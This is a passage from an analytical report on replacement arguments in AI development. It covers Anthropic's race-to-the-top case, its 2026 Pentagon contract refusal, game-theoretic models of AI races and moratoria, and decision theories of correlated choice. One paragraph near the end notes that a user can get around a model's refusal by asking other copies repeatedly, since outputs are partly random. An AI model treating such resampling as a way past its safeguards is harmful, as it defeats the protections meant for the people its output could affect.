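Anthropic also has an argument that doesn't require keeping anybody out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, in which companies compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Anthropic is meant to show that responsible practices are possible, and rivals then adopt them to attract staff and customers. In his November essay, he denied that the race means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He claims that a company run this way makes the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

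His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

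Amodei is describing the bottom row of the table, where rivals copy the newcomer's precautions. He also concedes some of the row above it, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker.

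Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the new policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies had introduced similar filters for bioweapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with comparable frameworks, and report that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

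The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused all this. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would write one. Some would presumably have written one without Anthropic's example, though governments might have asked for less if no company already had a framework.

The precautions that spread also mostly required little sacrifice. A company can write a framework or filter out questions about pathogens without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. By its own account this largely failed, because the tests were ambiguous and governments moved slowly. Anthropic itself then gave up the promise that required the most sacrifice. This fits a race to the top in the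 easier precautions, alongside an ordinary race in everything else.

Nobody has measured how much safer this copying made Anthropic's rivals, or how much Anthropic sped them up. In the example, the newcomer does good overall only if its rivals' risk ends up below about 4.5%. Amodei believes, based on Anthropic's record, that the company has done good overall in the real industry, but he founded it, and the record so far doesn't settle the question.

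### The Pentagon contract

On 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Two days later Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, even though he had told the company that others would accept them. In the same week, Anthropic used the replacement argument to justify dropping its promise to pause and rejected it as a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

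The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

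At the meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threat to compel Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his claim that he could easily replace it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

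OpenAI's contract covered the same two subjects in weaker terms. The published wording let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's limits would have applied even to legal uses, whereas OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly followed existing rules.

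It is harder to say how much the difference mattered in practice. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI may notice misuse that Anthropic would have missed.

To sign, Anthropic would have had to give up the two restrictions, which were the main reason to prefer it to another supplier. Schindler could run his factories badly from the inside, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using its product. At most, it could have claimed that signing would do more good because Claude would make fewer mistakes than a competitor's model, which is a weak reason to supply Claude for a job Anthropic thought it couldn't do reliably.

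### How complete the replacement was

The Pentagon found another supplier in hours, but removing Anthropic's products took much longer. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove them as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

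The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic, which it would have had little reason to do if it had a perfect substitute. Right after the designation, it told Anthropic "we are very close here", and in late August the government was still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

OpenAI might have signed even if Anthropic had agreed. In January Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI, so he would have wanted it from OpenAI either way. The speed of the agreement also suggests that talks were already under way. If OpenAI would have signed anyway, it replaced Anthropic only for the extra work it got because Claude had gone.

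So p was close to 1 if the act is supplying a capable model on the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth was right about that. It is much less clear that p was close to 1 for the two uses Anthropic objected to, mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Another company's willingness to sell doesn't show that the Pentagon used its model for either purpose, or that the model was good enough for either. Anthropic's refusal certainly kept Claude from being available on those terms. Any wider benefit depends on how much worse the other models were and on how other companies reacted.

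Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts over the refusal and told the court that cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because the ban also covered contractors. Some consumers switched from ChatGPT in support, which offset part of the loss. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

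The dispute could make other companies either more or less willing to refuse similar demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The dispute may also have made it easier for OpenAI to get limits in writing, or more embarrassing for it to sign without any. But every supplier has now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking being designated a threat to national security.

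## How one side's restraint changes what rivals do

The formula for the gain from abstaining assumes that an agent can estimate the chance of replacement, p, but not change it. That was roughly right for the Pentagon contract, since OpenAI might have signed regardless of what Anthropic did. It can be badly wrong for two states or companies that watch each other closely and race mainly because each expects the other to. If one holds back, or announces that it never will, the other's expectations change, and so does p.

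### Two games

Suppose two states can each either race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to each state, with the risk of disaster already counted.

| | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races while the other holds back | racer 3, other 0 | racer 5, other 0 |

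The games differ only in the reward for racing against a rival that holds back. In the trust game, that reward is less than the 4 that each side gets when both hold back, perhaps because even a lone racer may lose control of what it builds.

Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust game, holding back is worth 4t on average, and racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t, so holding back is better if t is above 2/3. A state that is 80% sure its rival will hold back expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. If it is only 50% sure, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

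The belief that "they will do it anyway" can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose two states would both rather hold back, but each puts the chance that the other will at 50%. Both race, and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each can then point to the other's programme as proof that it was right. A government that declares a race inevitable makes this outcome more likely, because its rival hears the declaration and lowers its estimate of t.

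In the prisoner's dilemma the argument is correct. Racing is worth 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so racing is better whatever t is. The rival faces the same payoffs and will race too. But the argument applies only when each state decides on its own. Both would still gain from an agreement to hold back that neither could break, so the argument is no reason to refuse one.

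The games also differ when one side moves first and the other can see its choice. In the trust game, a rival that sees restraint gets 4 by copying it and 3 by racing, so it copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 by racing, so the first state's restraint only gives the rival the lead.

Whether AI companies are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they would do if they knew that their rivals had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives on this from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Hassabis's answer fits the trust game, since in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better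 to carry on. Amodei's fits either game, because in both, companies do better if they all stop than if they all race. Neither answer proves much, because even a company that intends to race gains if its rivals believe it would stop.

### What repetition and verification change

Verification, meaning any way of checking what the other side is doing, can be enough in the trust game, because a state will hold back if it is confident that its rival is doing the same. It doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a state would still race even if it knew its rival had stopped. Getting that state to stop requires enforcement, which changes the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* makes this distinction and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. A penalty worth 2 for breaking an agreement would reduce the racer's payoff of 5 to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma into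 the trust game.

Repeated choices can have the same effect without a court or a treaty. Suppose that the states choose again every month, and that each will race permanently once it discovers that the other has raced. A state that cheats gets 5 a month instead of 4 until the other finds out, then 2 instead of 4 for as long as the contest lasts. It gains 1 a month before discovery and loses 2 a month afterwards, so cheating brings no net benefit on average if the contest has at least a 1 in 3 chance of lasting until the cheating is discovered. If the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month, the threat deters any cheating that the other side would discover within ten months. If the chance is 30%, the other side has to discover it within three months.

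This assumes that a cheat gets nothing extra when the contest ends. If a few months of secret racing could win it outright, as many people fear with superintelligence, rivals would have no chance to punish the cheat afterward. The threat of a renewed race therefore deters cheating less when the prize for winning is larger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. While the best AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without any agreement. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one happens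 depends on what each company expects the other to do.

The width of this middle band depends on how much a company loses when its rival advances. If it lost nothing, the band would disappear, because the company would have no reason to care what its rival did. In one worked example from inside the band, a leader slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then has to race anyway. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of only 1.5% is enough to keep it racing against a rival that always races.

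Companies can more easily sustain a pace that matches safety research when that research is faster, because they give up less growth by waiting for it. Secrecy makes this harder because a company can pull ahead before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half of full speed and new models stay hidden for six months, a company can gain the equivalent of three months' work on its rival. In the middle band, companies can keep to the slower pace only if models don't stay hidden for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could let rivals learn sooner that it is racing ahead.

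*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a company that stops can't start again. If news that a rival has stopped travels very slowly, two companies may never stop, and disaster is then certain. But if it travels faster, each would like the other to stop first, so that it can gain a little ground while it waits for confirmation. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible, though still better monitoring makes it possible again. If each company thinks the other is too likely never to stop, they race until disaster strikes.

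*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar middle range. If players must choose between always developing safely and always cutting corners, cutting corners is the only stable outcome when it carries less than about a 52% chance of disaster, and developing safely is the only stable outcome when the chance is above 92%. Between those figures, either can be stable. The percentages depend on the prizes in that game, so they don't show how dangerous real AI would have to become.

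*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues always loses by this measure, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides. A lone pause therefore counts as a loss however dangerous the technology is, and the model can't be used to judge whether the danger is great enough that the contest is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

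### More teams, and what they know

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

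Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds that amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

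**s = µ ÷ (en)**

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the level falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. An extra competitor makes every team less careful, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by being reckless.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity (e = 1):

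| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A higher µ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, which lowers the risk. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With µ at 1, reducing e to 0.5 lowers the risk in the top row from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five.

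Knowledge of teams' capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak gambles, because it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to cut corners if the second team is close. But if enmity between teams is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, since a weak team is then less likely to win.

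The dangerous information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is knowledge of who is ahead, in a race where each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh find that information usually helps, but in their model companies can see whether a rival has sped up and respond. A monitoring scheme could in principle show whether a company had sped up without revealing much about who was ahead, by reporting that the company had kept to an agreed limit without publishing how good its models were. In practice, an inspector would find it hard to confirm that the company had kept to the limit without learning a good deal about how good its models were.

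### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In the 2013 model, teams can choose any level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets two states choose only between racing and pausing. It concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest if losing control of it would be bad enough.

In their model, a state that raced and got to superintelligence first has a 15% chance of losing control of it, while a state that paused and still got there first has no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. C* is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. (They call it C, but this report already uses C for the good an agent gives up by abstaining.) The model also includes the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty about whether and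 how anyone can build superintelligence.

Between equal rivals with low uncertainty, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of C* at which pausing becomes the better choice:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C* above 1.6 | C* above 8.9 |
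| 1 | 0.2 | C* above 0.8 | C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C* above 0.8 | C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, a government is in a trust game if it thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good. It should then pause or race according to which it is confident its rival will do. If that ratio is below 1.6, it should race whatever its rival does, and it should pause whatever its rival does only if the ratio is above 8.9. A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier. More uncertainty does too, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure to gain from it.

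Unequal rivals may do best with different strategies. Suppose, again with the top row's assumptions, that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. When C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. This weakens the hope that a leading country could set an example by pausing.

The model's assumptions also favor pausing. It treats a pause as a temporary halt to make the technology safe, after which one of the states still reaches superintelligence, with no risk. A state that expected a moratorium to last for decades, or to end with the safety problem unsolved, would have less reason to join. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face elections every four years. As evidence that governments are coming to see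 C* as higher, they cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing worry, but it does not show that any government considers losing control worse than losing the race.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma its opponents assume, in which a side that races alone gets 4, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a side that holds back while the other races gets 0. It lowers the payoff when both race to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres behind it, and a small lead might bring little military advantage.

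These changes don't quite turn the game into the trust game. Racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, at 3 each, but racing is still better against a racer, by 1 to 0, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. If the lone racer's payoff were 2.5, holding back would be better whenever t was above 2/3, as in the trust game. The paper gives a reason to set that payoff below 3, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but it leaves this out of its tables.

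So the paper's case depends on its other claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Racing convinces the rival that it has to race too, while holding back keeps open the possibility of agreements, or of deterring the rival with threats of sabotage. The paper accepts that such threats could escalate into war. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the state does.

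### Should the United States pause first?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about whether the United States should stop before China agrees to. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wants democratic countries to slow down only as far as their lead allows, while seeking cooperation with China and keeping their limits on chip exports. In September he had proposed three steps, the last of which was to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

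Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China". It should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should have its companies resume as slowly as they can without losing, while trying to slow China down by other means.

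Lifland's fallback makes his proposal much less risky than it first appears. In the trust game, holding back against a racer is worth 0 because the choice is final. A country that can notice the race and restart in time loses less. If that outcome is worth 1.5, holding back is best whenever t is above 1/3, so the country needs only half as much confidence in its rival. A real pause is also better evidence of a country's intentions than a promise, since a government that meant to race would lose time by pausing.

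But the fallback works only if American intelligence agencies would notice a Chinese sprint before it erased a lead of several months. Restarting could also be slow if investors and researchers had left. And the fallback wouldn't make the proposal work in a prisoner's dilemma, where China would do best to use the pause to catch up. Amodei can reject a lone pause even in the trust game if he thinks China is very unlikely to hold back and defeat by an authoritarian state would be nearly as bad as extinction.

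Much therefore depends on what China is trying to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. *Against racing to AGI* made a similar case in 2025, pointing out that researchers still moved between countries and that companies were giving away many of their best models. The two papers share two authors, one of whom also worked on the moratorium model, so the three are not independent judgements.

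Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu is a company executive rather than a government official, but so are most of the Americans who talk about superintelligence. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide.

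Even if China isn't racing now, American talk of a race could change that. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An official in Beijing who reads this has good reason to lower t. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington's actions have been less consistent than its talk, since it has also loosened some controls on advanced chips.

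The two governments began talking about AI in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement after the talks included it.

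This shows that both governments are willing to discuss the danger, which counts against the view that China would race whatever anyone else did. It does little to raise t, because neither government could use an accident hotline to find out whether a laboratory in the other country is training a more powerful model. It could still affect what each side wants. If a serious accident happened and both governments learned the details quickly, both might conclude that losing control would be worse than they had thought. In the moratorium model, that could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and they would then need a way to check on each other.

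## Choosing when others reason the same way

A chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory usually has no contact with the next candidate, so her refusal can't change his mind. But he may be weighing the same excuse, that refusing is pointless because someone like her would take the job anyway. If so, her decision is evidence of what he will decide, and philosophers disagree about whether that should affect her choice.

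### Whether a clue is a reason

The disagreement is sharpest in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*. The twins sit in separate rooms and know that they think exactly alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

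Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose an act based on what it would cause. Neither twin can affect what happens in the other room, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, so a causal theorist defects. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Cooperating would be excellent news because it would mean that the other twin was cooperating too, so an evidential theorist cooperates. Two evidential theorists therefore leave with a million dollars each, while two causal theorists leave with a thousand each.

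Few people have a twin of this kind, but weak similarities can add up in a large group. Suppose 500 people are in much the same position as you, and you think each has a 32% chance of abstaining if you abstain and a 30% chance if you don't. An evidential theorist expects 10 more of them (500 × 0.02) to abstain if you do and counts this in favour of abstaining, while a causal theorist doesn't, because your choice doesn't cause theirs.

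The ten others also give something up when they abstain. Suppose each abstention prevents 1 unit of harm and makes the abstainer 5 units worse off. The causal theorist gets 1 − 5 = −4 and doesn't abstain. An evidential theorist who counts only her own loss gets 11 − 5 = 6 and abstains. But one who counts everyone's losses equally gets 11 − 55 = −44, eleven times the causal theorist's result, so she doesn't abstain. For her, the others' similarity to her changes the decision only if abstentions achieve more together than they do separately.

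Causal and evidential theorists often disagree in replacement cases, because a refusal achieves most when the next person refuses as well. In the opening example, H and H′ were 100, p was 0.9, R was zero and C was 5, so the gain from abstaining was 5. Now suppose that learning that I abstain would lower my estimate of p to 0.6. A causal theorist who starts from 0.9 still uses that figure, while the evidential theorist uses 0.6 and gets a gain of 100 − 60 + 0 − 5 = 35. Both abstain here. But if C is 20, the gain is −10 with p at 0.9 and 20 with p at 0.6, so only the evidential theorist abstains. They disagree whenever C is between 10 and 40.

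The causal theorist's answer is less stable here than in the twins' case. Defecting is better for each twin whatever the other does, but how much good the chemist's refusal would do depends on what other candidates would do. If she notices a strong inclination to refuse, and takes it as a sign that others share it, her estimate of p falls. Once it is below 0.8, she can refuse on purely causal grounds, even with C at 20. If she is inclined to accept, her estimate stays near 0.9 and accepting looks right. Either choice can therefore seem justified to her once she has settled on it.

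### How alike people have to be

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated how much likeness an evidential theorist needs. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets a million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand behind. If r is the thousand divided by the million, leaving it is better news whenever the average chance that the two decide alike is above

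**(1 + r) ÷ 2**

which comes to 50.05%. Almost any resemblance is enough, because the temptation is tiny compared with what is at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma between two states in the previous section, the same reasoning favours holding back only if the chance that they decide alike is above 5/7, or about 71%. People who want to appeal to likeness therefore need a good deal more of it when going ahead is worth a lot.

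Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, because, he said, a prisoner will be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". A chemist who refuses a job only because refusing would be good news about other chemists has done nothing to make them refuse. Leslie (1991) replied that with a perfect double, the distinction between correlation and influence hardly matters. If my double is certain to throw a stone when I do, I can make sure that he throws one by throwing mine. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as causing for guaranteeing that something gets done. But the guarantee requires a perfect double, which other applicants for a job are not.

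The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried to get the same result from shared rationality. As Hofstadter (1985) recounts in *Metamagical Themas*, he wrote to 20 friends in 1983 and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice applying to their pairings with all 19 others. If both people in a pair cooperated, each would get $3, and if both defected, each would get $1. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would therefore make $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

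Hofstadter argued that if reasoning can determine the right choice, it determines the same choice for everyone, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players who know this about each other will all make the same choice, so they only need to decide whether $57 is better than $19. He called such players superrational.

Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even most of the cooperators didn't reason as Hofstadter had hoped. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. So even bright people who all knew Hofstadter and had read the same letter were far from reasoning alike.

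One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, guessed that about a third of the others would, and concluded that he should defect. His guess was close to the 30% who did cooperate. People's own leanings can be a good guide to what a group will do, even when their final choices differ. Someone who is tempted to say "if I don't, someone else will" therefore has some evidence that other people are tempted too.

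Superrational players are also vulnerable to doubt. In a game that the mathematician Bob Wolf suggested to Hofstadter, 20 people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining pays better on average only if each of the other 19 has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. A player who wavers slightly will suspect that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". The same doubt can build in a large group of people who could each fill one vacancy, because it takes only one of them to fill it.

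### Shared reasoning and mere correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the twins should cooperate, but they think evidential theorists count too many correlations. They imagine a world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the standard version of evidential theory, people there should give up smoking because it is evidence that they have the lesion, even though quitting would not prevent cancer.

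Their alternative, functional decision theory, is the view that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a procedure and choose the output that would have the best results everywhere that procedure is running. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they are doing the same sum. If both also happen to be pink, repainting one doesn't change the other. A functional decision theorist takes into account matches that come from running the same procedure, like the shared answer, and ignores coincidental ones, like the shared color.

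A functional theorist would then ask what caused the ten further abstentions among 500 people. Suppose six are due to an upbringing that made people like you squeamish about weapons, whatever arguments they later heard, and four come from people following the same argument as you. The functional theorist counts four, the evidential theorist counts all ten, and the causal theorist counts none.

In an example closer to collective refusal, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Causal theorists stay home unless they are already convinced the other nine will vote. Functional theorists who know they all reason alike will vote.

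The theory requires an agent to imagine her procedure giving an output that it does not give, which is rather like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals some other number and asking what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. The theory is also hard to apply to people. Two chemists with different debts and families may use the same words to justify taking a job without having followed the same procedure, and neither can easily check whether they did.

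Computer programs may be the best real examples, since they are easier to copy and predict than people. If one copy of an AI model refuses a request, the user can ask another copy, which is about as similar to the first as a replacement could be. So it makes sense for the model's designers to treat a refusal as a policy for all the copies. But the copies may answer differently because their output is usually partly random, and a user who can try 20 times needs only one of them to agree.

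### What a group can do

Other philosophers and economists keep the ordinary view of causation but ask what people could change together, rather than what each could change alone. For example, a weapons laboratory might have ten posts and twelve chemists able to fill them. Four will accept a post whatever the others do. The other eight would rather the laboratory had no staff, and would refuse if refusing did any good. If only one of them refuses, eleven candidates are left and the laboratory still fills all its posts, so each of the eight can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing. But if all eight refuse, six posts stay empty.

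In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the legal philosopher Donald Regan designed a theory for groups like this, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism. Each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to help bring about the best outcome, then does their part in the best plan for that group, taking as given what everyone outside it will do. The eight chemists should therefore refuse together. If the laboratory had only four posts, the other four chemists would fill them all, so the eight's refusal would not keep any post empty.

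One uncooperative rival matters less when there are more positions to fill. A rival who doesn't share the group's reasoning can take a single job or contract and make everyone else's refusal ineffective, but can take only one of ten posts. A group of companies that would all stop if the others did has to ask how much of the work a company outside the group could take over, and how soon.

Judging each act separately can leave even well-meaning people stuck with a worse outcome. In Regan's example, Whiff and Poof can each push a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. As in the trust game, they can end up with 6 instead of 10 because neither expects the other to push. Telling everyone to do what would be best if everyone did it has the opposite problem. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, points out that such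 rules go wrong when you are the only person following them. If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff would make things worse by pushing alone. Regan avoids both mistakes by having people find out who is co-operating before they decide.

Finding out can be difficult, because each co-operator has to know that the others mean well and understand the situation, and ideally that the others know this about them, and so on without end. Regan thinks the first few levels of this knowledge are enough, provided nobody has a false belief at a higher level. Colleagues can learn this much by talking, but strangers applying for the same job usually can't. The July 2026 petition by employees of AI companies gave them some of this knowledge by showing how many others wanted development to slow down, although signing it was not a promise to refuse anything.

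The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the others will do?", then does her part. If Whiff and Poof reasoned this way, they would both push without first having to predict each other's choice. Bacharach allowed for the chance that some members are not reasoning as a team, which can change the best plan. Sugden held that members have reason to do their part only if they can be confident that the others are reasoning the same way. Team reasoning therefore suits people who already see themselves as a group, such as a department or a profession, better than it suits competitors.

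### Fishing on a shared lake

Many decisions are about how much to do, and for these the economist John Roemer has a simpler proposal. In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) has each person ask, "what action would I most like all of us to take?" If everyone gives the same answer, E\*, it is what he calls a simple Kantian equilibrium. In symbols, for every person i and every alternative E,

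**Vᵢ(E\*, …, E\*) ≥ Vᵢ(E, …, E)**

where Vᵢ is what the outcome is worth to person i. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each person instead does what is best for them while treating everyone else's actions as fixed.

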